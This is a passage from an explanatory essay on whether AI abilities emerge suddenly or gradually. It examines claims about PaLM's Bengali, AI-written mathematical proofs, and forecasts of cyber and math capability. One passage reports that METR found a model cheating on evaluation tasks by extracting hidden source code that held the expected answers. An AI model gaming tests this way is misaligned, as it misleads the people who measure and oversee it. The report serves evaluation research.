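The Daily Beast gives a slightly lower number from the same paper, about 194 million. The two figures would roughly agree if the percentage excludes computer code, which made up 5 percent of the data, because 0.026 percent of the remaining 741 billion tokens is 193 million. Fox News gives the share as 0.006 percent, but that would be only 47 million tokens and is probably a mistake.

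A tiny share of PaLM's data is still a lot of text. Even if a Bengali word takes three tokens on average, 194 million tokens are about 65 million words, or about 650 books of 100,000 words each. Mitchell concluded that the prompt had only led PaLM to use Bengali it had already learned in training, rather than teaching it a new language.

Pichai's claim about parallel sentences was harder to check, because nobody had labeled the translations in PaLM's data. The claim was not absurd, since in the same keynote he announced 24 new languages for Google Translate, added using a method that learns to translate a language without seeing direct translations of it.

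A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) reported in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* that they had searched all 780 billion tokens. Two of the three worked at Google. They used software to label the language of each token and pick out passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. A second program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they counted two sentences as a translation pair if their lists were close enough.

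They found more than 30 million pairs, with at least thousands for each of the 44 languages, including Bengali. To check that the pairs were real translations, they trained a separate French-to-English system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. They tested only French this way and warn that their tools may be less accurate for languages with less text, so some of the Bengali pairs may be false matches. But it is very unlikely that all of them are, so Pichai's claim was almost certainly wrong too.

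### What remains of the Bengali claim

PaLM could still translate. Briakou and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia sentences, along with two smaller models that they trained on a sample with the same proportions of English, non-English, bilingual and translated text. These are the average BLEU scores for translating into English without any examples in the prompt:

| Parameters | French, German, Spanish and Italian | 29 languages with little training text, including Bengali |
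|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.5 | 0.3 |
| 8 billion | 24.0 | 2.6 |
| 540 billion (PaLM) | 37.6 | 30.9 |

The last column looks much like the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected, but it doesn't show that size was the cause. The small models trained on about 105 billion tokens, a seventh of PaLM's total, and BLEU can exaggerate a gradual improvement.

The researchers also removed the translation pairs from the small models' training data. For the four European languages, this cut the smaller model's score from 12.5 to 5.1, but the larger one's only from 24.0 to 22.2. When they then removed almost all text that wasn't English, the larger model still scored 17.3. It did this only with languages in the Latin alphabet, where it could use similar words and scraps of foreign text that the filters had missed. So translation pairs explain part of the ability, and a smaller part in the larger model.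 The experiment provides little evidence about Bengali, because neither small model could really translate the languages in that group even before the removals.

Another of their results supports Mitchell's account of prompting. When they prompted PaLM to translate from English and named the target language in English, as in "French:", it often replied in the wrong language. Using the language's own name, as in "Français:", raised the share of replies in the right language from 69 to 97 percent. PaLM had received no further training, so it must already have had the skill. With five solved examples in the prompt, the choice of label hardly mattered.

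Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed to have left Bengali out of PaLM's training. Post said that Google had trained PaLM only to complete sentences in many languages, not to translate or answer questions, and that the model had learned these "emergent capabilities on its own".

Post is right that translation was unprogrammed, in the sense that nobody set it as a task. But the difference between completing sentences and translating is smaller than the statement implies. When a web page gives a sentence in French and then in English, a model that predicts the English is practicing translation. Some pages even label the two versions the way researchers do in their prompts. Such labels were rare for the 29 languages in the table's last column, with only 224 found in total, so PaLM must have learned to translate Bengali mostly from text without them.

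PaLM learned to translate Bengali from about 200 million tokens of Bengali text and at least a few thousand translated sentences, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. This is a real example of an unprogrammed ability, but it is much less strange than a machine learning a language it has never seen.

### Bender on mystery and accountability

Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", accused CBS and Google of promoting hype. She asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it, and said that Manyika had ignored or hidden the Bengali in the training data. In *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quoted by Bjarnason (2023), Bender argues that a system's performance will naturally look surprising if a company keeps people from knowing what is in its training data.

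Bender's other complaint was about responsibility. Pelley had asked Pichai why Google had "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it, and Pichai answered that nobody fully understands the human mind either. According to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", since companies don't release human beings as products. She thinks the comparison invites people to see Bard as something like a person whose behavior they have to put up with, and lets a company avoid accountability or sell its system as a magical, autonomous being. She also told BuzzFeed News that talk of "mysterious 'emergent' properties" makes it harder to write good regulation.

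This goes beyond the objection that "emergence" is an empty word, because an empty explanation can still benefit a company. It also fits the Bengali case fairly well. Nobody could explain in detail how PaLM's parameters produce a translation. People at Google also didn't know what was in PaLM's training data, although Google could look this up and had partly published it in its own paper. In the broadcast, Pelley presented the result of not knowing the training data as an example of not understanding how the model works.

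The evidence does not show that anyone meant to deceive. Mitchell first posted that the claim appeared to be a lie, but also suspected that Google's executives didn't understand how the system worked. If so, they may have believed what they said. CBS did not respond on the record when BuzzFeed News asked about the criticism. Its online transcript still contains Pelley's sentence, with a note saying only that editors had changed the text to match the video.

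Pichai's comparison with the mind resembles Turner's comparison with atoms, but Turner was discussing whether AI systems can have interesting abilities. Pichai was answering Pelley's question about whether Google should have released a product, and facts about brains are irrelevant to that question.

### Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems, some of the hundreds of questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found solutions in the existing literature.

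The mistake was to take "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problem. A problem stays on a list of open problems until whoever keeps the list learns of a solution. When a list has hundreds of problems, some of them obscure, a solution published in a journal can go unnoticed for years.

Finding such papers is a useful skill, because a keyword search can miss a paper that solves a problem without mentioning Erdős or that states the result in unfamiliar terms. But finding an existing proof does not show that a system can write a new one.

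Checking a published description of the training data, as Mitchell did, might not have caught this error, because a chatbot with a search engine can find an answer that was never in its training data. Checkers therefore need to find out whether the answer already existed anywhere the system could reach.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A year later, OpenAI announced mathematical results that held up much better. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model and reported solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on that manuscript.

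About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had such code. It also explains what to check before relying on a Lean proof, starting with whether the theorem in the code is the same as the one in the paper.

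The post gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

when $n$ is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but in Lean these include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would accept this as a well-formed statement, although it is false and so has no proof.

A more common problem in the October release was that the code proved less than the paper. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims to have proved Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the paper's code is only a corollary from the paper, though Xena still calls it an impressive achievement.

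Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work, because Lean's main library doesn't yet contain some of the concepts that advanced mathematics needs, and people have to define them first. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond that library.

Anthropic asked the post's writer to examine a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's computer ran out of memory, and the writer told Anthropic that no judgment was possible until the code had run. Anthropic then lent the writer a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code ran on it.

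In December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure, which is what makes calculus possible on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying manuscripts go further and argue that there are infinitely many such spaces.

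Mathematicians with no interest in promoting OpenAI accept that the ability is real. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a post about the October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", with or without Lean. They wrote it partly to warn against enthusiasts who want to formalize everything as fast as possible.

Outsiders can check the proofs but can't run the model themselves, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers objected to this. A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it, but the lack of access limits what researchers can learn about the model, such as how often it would succeed on new problems of their own choosing. OpenAI did disclose that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which lets readers estimate how often it succeeded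 on those. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent.

### Questions to ask about the next claim

These cases suggest that a reader checking a company's next announcement should first ask exactly what the system is supposed to have done. Unlike "all of Bengali," a claim such as "PaLM scores 30 on BLEU when it translates these 1,012 sentences from Bengali into English" can be tested.

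The next step is to check where the answer could have come from. For a language, this means finding out how much of it was in the training data and whether the data included translations. For a mathematical problem, it means searching the literature, preferably with help from someone in the field. If a company doesn't publish its training data, outsiders can test the model with questions written after training ended, or with sums whose numbers are so long that no text is likely to contain them.

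It also matters who ran the test and who chose the examples. In the 2022 keynote, PaLM correctly answered a question in Bengali about popular pizza toppings in New York, although it had probably seen little on the subject in that language. This suggests that PaLM could combine knowledge from English with its Bengali. But Google picked the question, and the audience couldn't see how PaLM did on others. Briakou and colleagues used a public set of test sentences and reported average scores, which is better evidence even though two of them worked for Google.

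Finally, a reader should ask which parts of the test, if any, someone else can repeat. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can recheck a Lean proof. Anyone can ask a public chatbot the same questions, although the company may have changed the model since the test. If only the company can use the model, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how the results came about.

Some checks take only minutes. In the same segment of *60 Minutes*, Bard wrote an essay on inflation and recommended five books. CBS looked them up a few days later and told viewers that none of them existed. CBS could have checked the claim about Bengali just as easily by looking in Google's paper.

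### What one failed or verified claim can support

The Daily Beast's article on the broadcast correctly reports that PaLM had trained on Bengali, but then dismisses such systems as "text predictors like the ones you have on your phone". The second claim does not follow from the first. Mitchell had refuted only a claim about where PaLM's ability came from. Mitchell's explanation assumes that PaLM knew Bengali, since a prompt can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have.

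The Erdős announcement doesn't support the dismissal either. Even if GPT-5 did not prove those theorems, it or a later model might prove others, and within about a year an OpenAI model did. A string of false announcements is a good reason to trust a company's publicity less, but it is much weaker evidence about what the company's systems can do.

People can also infer too much from a claim that holds up. The October proofs show that a language model can settle questions that mathematicians had left open, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has no real abilities. But they don't show that the ability was emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI's release doesn't compare models of different sizes. The ability was not entirely unexpected either, since OpenAI presumably gave its model 4,000 problems in the hope that it could solve some.

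The proofs also don't make other claims about AI more credible unless those claims can pass a similar test. Mathematics is unusual because a short program can check the result, so no one has to trust whoever produced it. No such check exists for Pelley's remark that a poem by Bard showed "breathtaking insight into the mystery of faith".

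## Sudden or gradual: what each means for forecasting and for risk

Checking a proof or searching the training data can settle what an existing system has done, but governments and companies also have to plan for systems that don't exist yet. If abilities grow gradually, people can learn from a weaker model's partial successes and deal with problems while they are small. If abilities appear suddenly, safety tests on today's model are little guide to the next one.

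The question also matters to people who aren't worried about AI, because they often point to tasks that current systems fail. Those failures aren't very reassuring by themselves on either view. If abilities can jump, a failure today is weak evidence about next year, and if they grow steadily, a score of 10 percent today may be an early sign of 90 percent later.

### Steinhardt's argument from broken trends

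In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used Anderson's idea to argue that future AI systems will differ in kind from present ones. In a series of blog posts also titled "More Is Different", he uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from having more of something, and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. For example, a chain reaction starts suddenly once there is enough uranium in one place, whereas a growing society can gradually free more people from farming to specialize in other work.

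Most machine learning researchers predict the future by extending trends. Steinhardt lists four occasions when something new broke the trend. Around 1995, cheap storage made it practical to learn from large collections of data. A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Around 2015, faster computers made it practical to train networks with many layers. In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up tasks from examples in its prompt. In 2021, researchers described "grokking", in which a small network memorizes its training examples within 1,000 steps but only begins to handle new ones after about 100,000. The gaps between these dates are shrinking, so Steinhardt expects trends to break increasingly often, which would make trend extrapolation "self-defeating".

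Four dates are very little evidence for an acceleration, and Steinhardt concedes that he may have favored recent and convenient examples. The examples also differ in how sudden they were. Storage got cheaper over many years, and anyone could follow its price. The evidence for learning from prompts includes a graph on which GPT-3's translation score rises from 5 to 25 BLEU between 100 million and 400 million parameters. But BLEU makes gradual progress look steeper. If the score grows roughly as $p^{2.5}$, where $p$ is the probability of getting each word right, then $p$ only had to about double to produce that rise. Grokking is abrupt, but it comes from longer training, not from a larger network.

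The examples are better evidence that the changes were different in kind than that they were sudden. Much of Steinhardt's argument needs only the difference in kind, since cheap storage changed the field completely without a sudden jump. A reader objected that the examples show only that such changes are hard to predict, not that philosophical thought experiments predict them any better. Steinhardt replied that he was not claiming philosophy was superior, and that he would give it about the same weight as data, while he thinks most of the field would give it 5 percent.

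### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, argued that smooth loss encourages companies to build larger models, while uneven abilities make the effects of releasing them hard to predict. A company can calculate how much data and computation it needs to reach a given loss, and a lower loss usually brings better performance on many tasks. This makes a larger model a safer investment. But the company can't calculate which particular abilities the model will have, including harmful ones.

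Besides GPT-3's addition, they give two examples of abrupt gains. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, and the version with 280 billion scored 60. The second example is weaker, because the gain was faster than before but still only a doubling. When Google doubled the size of a model that writes programs, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent.

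The same paper describes a kind of surprise that doesn't depend on jumps. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic, so the game in effect gave them access to all of GPT-3. Even if every ability grew smoothly, nobody would have a graph of an ability they hadn't thought to test. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring doesn't apply to untested abilities, because there are no scores to recalculate.

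### How a finding about metrics became reassurance

In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, suggested that the "mirage" paper might resolve that concern. It said readers need not worry about people creating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, by accident. Schaeffer added that such AI might still have huge consequences, but that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

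The article also states that large language models are not greater than the sum of their parts. The "mirage" paper doesn't show this, because it compares small models with large ones, not a model with its parts.

The headline of Vice's *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers* goes further and suggests that the abilities themselves, and any reason to fear them, are imaginary. The article defines an emergent ability as one that a large model suddenly displays without having been designed for it. This definition includes the "unprogrammed" meaning of the word, but the paper disputes only the suddenness.

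The three researchers gave some support to the reassuring reading. In an email to Vice, they described the fear that one model might be trustworthy and the next, with more data or parameters, might unpredictably become deceptive or malicious, and replied that they had found "no giant leap of capability". But whether a model deceives people depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities, so steady improvement at adding numbers is not evidence about deception.

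### What a smooth measure has to predict

Even if every ability improves smoothly under some metric, an ability could still reach a dangerous level. Gradual improvement would give people time to respond if they were tracking that metric and knew what level was dangerous.

The researchers gave Vice the example of rating baseball players. If we rate players by how far they hit the ball on average, the ratings vary smoothly. If we rate them by whether that average exceeds 325 feet, most players get a zero. The researchers say both metrics are valid, but if someone wants to know who will hit the ball over a fence, average distance is useful only for predicting that.

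Small errors in a smooth forecast can become large errors in the outcome. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A forecaster predicts that next year's model will get each step right 95 percent of the time.

| Actual success rate per step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 93% | 10% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 97% | 38% |

A forecast of success per step that was off by two percentage points would look excellent on a graph, but the error would halve or double the estimated chance of a successful attack.

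Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and one wrong option 0.35, so it gets the question wrong. A later model that gives the correct option 0.28 and each of the other three 0.24 gets it right, although its probability for the correct option is lower. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability will be divided among all four options. Schaeffer returned to this problem in 2024 with another group of colleagues.

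### Attempts to predict an ability before it appears

Forecasting is easiest once scores have begun to rise, and hard while every existing model still scores at chance level on a test. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got some information from such models by training them further on examples of the task. Scores then began to rise in weaker models (those with a higher loss) than when the prompt only included a few examples. With more training examples, scores began to rise in even weaker models.

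They describe the score of a model with pretraining loss $\ell$ as

$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E - \ell,\ 0) + B$$

where $B$ is roughly the score from guessing, $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins, and $A$ is how steep it is. The starting point depends on the number of training examples $D$ according to

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The constants come from fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data. Reducing $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt then gives a prediction of when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

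They tested this with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with up to 13 billion parameters, on four benchmarks that included MMLU and grade-school math. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. In some cases, the models they used for the prediction had received only a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. They also found that the jumps on MMLU and the common-sense benchmark remained under a continuous metric based on probabilities.

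This is real progress on Wei's complaint that nobody could predict where the flat part of a curve would end. It means that some models that seem unable to do a task are measurably close to learning it. But a factor of four in training computation is not much warning. GPT-3's two largest versions differed about 13-fold in size, and so in training computation, since both were trained on the same amount of text. The method also needs training examples, often several hundred, which are easy to get for school math and much harder to get for tasks like breaking into an unfamiliar network. Snell and colleagues also knew in advance where the scores on their four benchmarks would rise. Predictions from pretraining loss may also miss the gains that now come from reinforcement learning.

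In May 2026 Stanford HAI announced another approach to predicting how the largest models will scale. It borrows from the statistics of educational testing and greatly reduces the computation needed, which would let researchers test far more predictions.

Some forecasters extend a trend across released models rather than relying on small ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this "time horizon" was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. The time horizon would grow about threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

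Then two models beat both trends by a wide margin. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and it cautions that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

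Time horizons are smooth by design, but they also depend on scoring decisions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that estimates them for software tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, and on tasks of over 270 hours if it counts as success, though METR's tests can't reliably measure horizons that long. With a doubling time of about four months, which is roughly what AISI derives from METR's results, the gap between the two figures equals about a year and a half of progress. AISI also reports that raising the limits on computation changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

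### From no solved runs to all of them

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run and that a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, never had. The run counts, times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

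| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they don't explain why the older model failed.

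It surprised the testers. AISI spent five months building the range, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected the range to hold for a lot longer. Thesis9 adds that AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year.

When a model goes from failing every run to passing every run, the change in its true success rate can be smaller than it looks if there were only a few pass-or-fail runs. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 28 percent chance of failing 12 times in a row, and one that succeeds 76 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 11 times out of 11. So the true change could have been from 10 to 76 percent. In the 32-step example, that would require success per step to rise from 93 to 99 percent, which sounds modest but makes errors eight times rarer.

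The pass rates also can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck at the first obstacle or the last. AISI did publish partial scores for an easier, 32-step range called The Last Ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10.

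The average rose from 16 steps for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, mostly because Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs. Those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, and the other seven averaged about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6. Perhaps a model that gets past some obstacle in the middle can usually finish, but ten runs are too few to be sure. They do show that an average partial score can rise smoothly while individual attempts divide into successes and failures, much as Zhao and colleagues' training runs did.

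Other tests allow a graded comparison of the two OpenAI models on either side of the Zero Energy jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, measures success on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. The categories are only a rough guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27 to 59 percent.

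GPT-5.6 Sol was already a fairly capable attacker. The new model roughly doubled its success rate on most of these tests and more than quadrupled it on the easy challenges, which is a large improvement for one generation. The previous generation's improvement was smaller in at least one respect. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. Hacking ability seems to have grown unevenly rather than appeared all at once.

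None of this establishes an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense, which requires a comparison across scale. The models may differ in size, training text, reinforcement learning and much else. Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so the comparison may partly be between two product tiers. Thesis9 also reports that AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. These distinctions matter less than the result to a company with a network to protect. In July, OpenAI's newest model could not break into such a network under AISI's test conditions, and by December two of its successors could do it reliably.

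### FrontierMath and forecasts that were too slow

In mathematics, forecasters recorded their expectations in advance for a benchmark whose scores were graded and public. The benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of very difficult problems with known answers. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of it by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

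The same thing happened with a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, and models scored 53 percent a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

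Todd gives two reasons for the mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20.

That rule has to break down near the top of a test, because a score of 80 percent can't double. A common way to describe the whole course is an S-shaped curve, on which a score $S$ (as a fraction) changes at the rate

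$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r\,S\,(1-S)$$

With $r$ constant, a model at 50 percent gains percentage points about 13 times as fast as a model at 2 percent. Someone who extended a straight line from a year of slow early gains would badly underestimate later scores, even though the underlying rate of progress had not changed.

So FrontierMath is evidence against the idea that people will see advanced AI coming just because its scores rise gradually, but it isn't evidence of a sudden jump. The 40 and 94 percent figures are nine months apart, and a few data points like these fit an S-shaped curve as well as they fit a sudden jump. A forecast can also fail because the forecaster guessed the wrong speed. Todd corrected for both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then, as one would expect if progress was following a predictable trend.

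Forecasters have also overestimated the speed of progress. "AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025, described an especially rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the speed they had predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75 percent. Todd, like most forecasters, was also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

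The size of Todd's error still matters for anyone who plans to wait for warning signs. Someone who relied on the August 2025 forecast would have expected more than four years to prepare for AI that could solve nearly all of FrontierMath, but would have had only 13 months.
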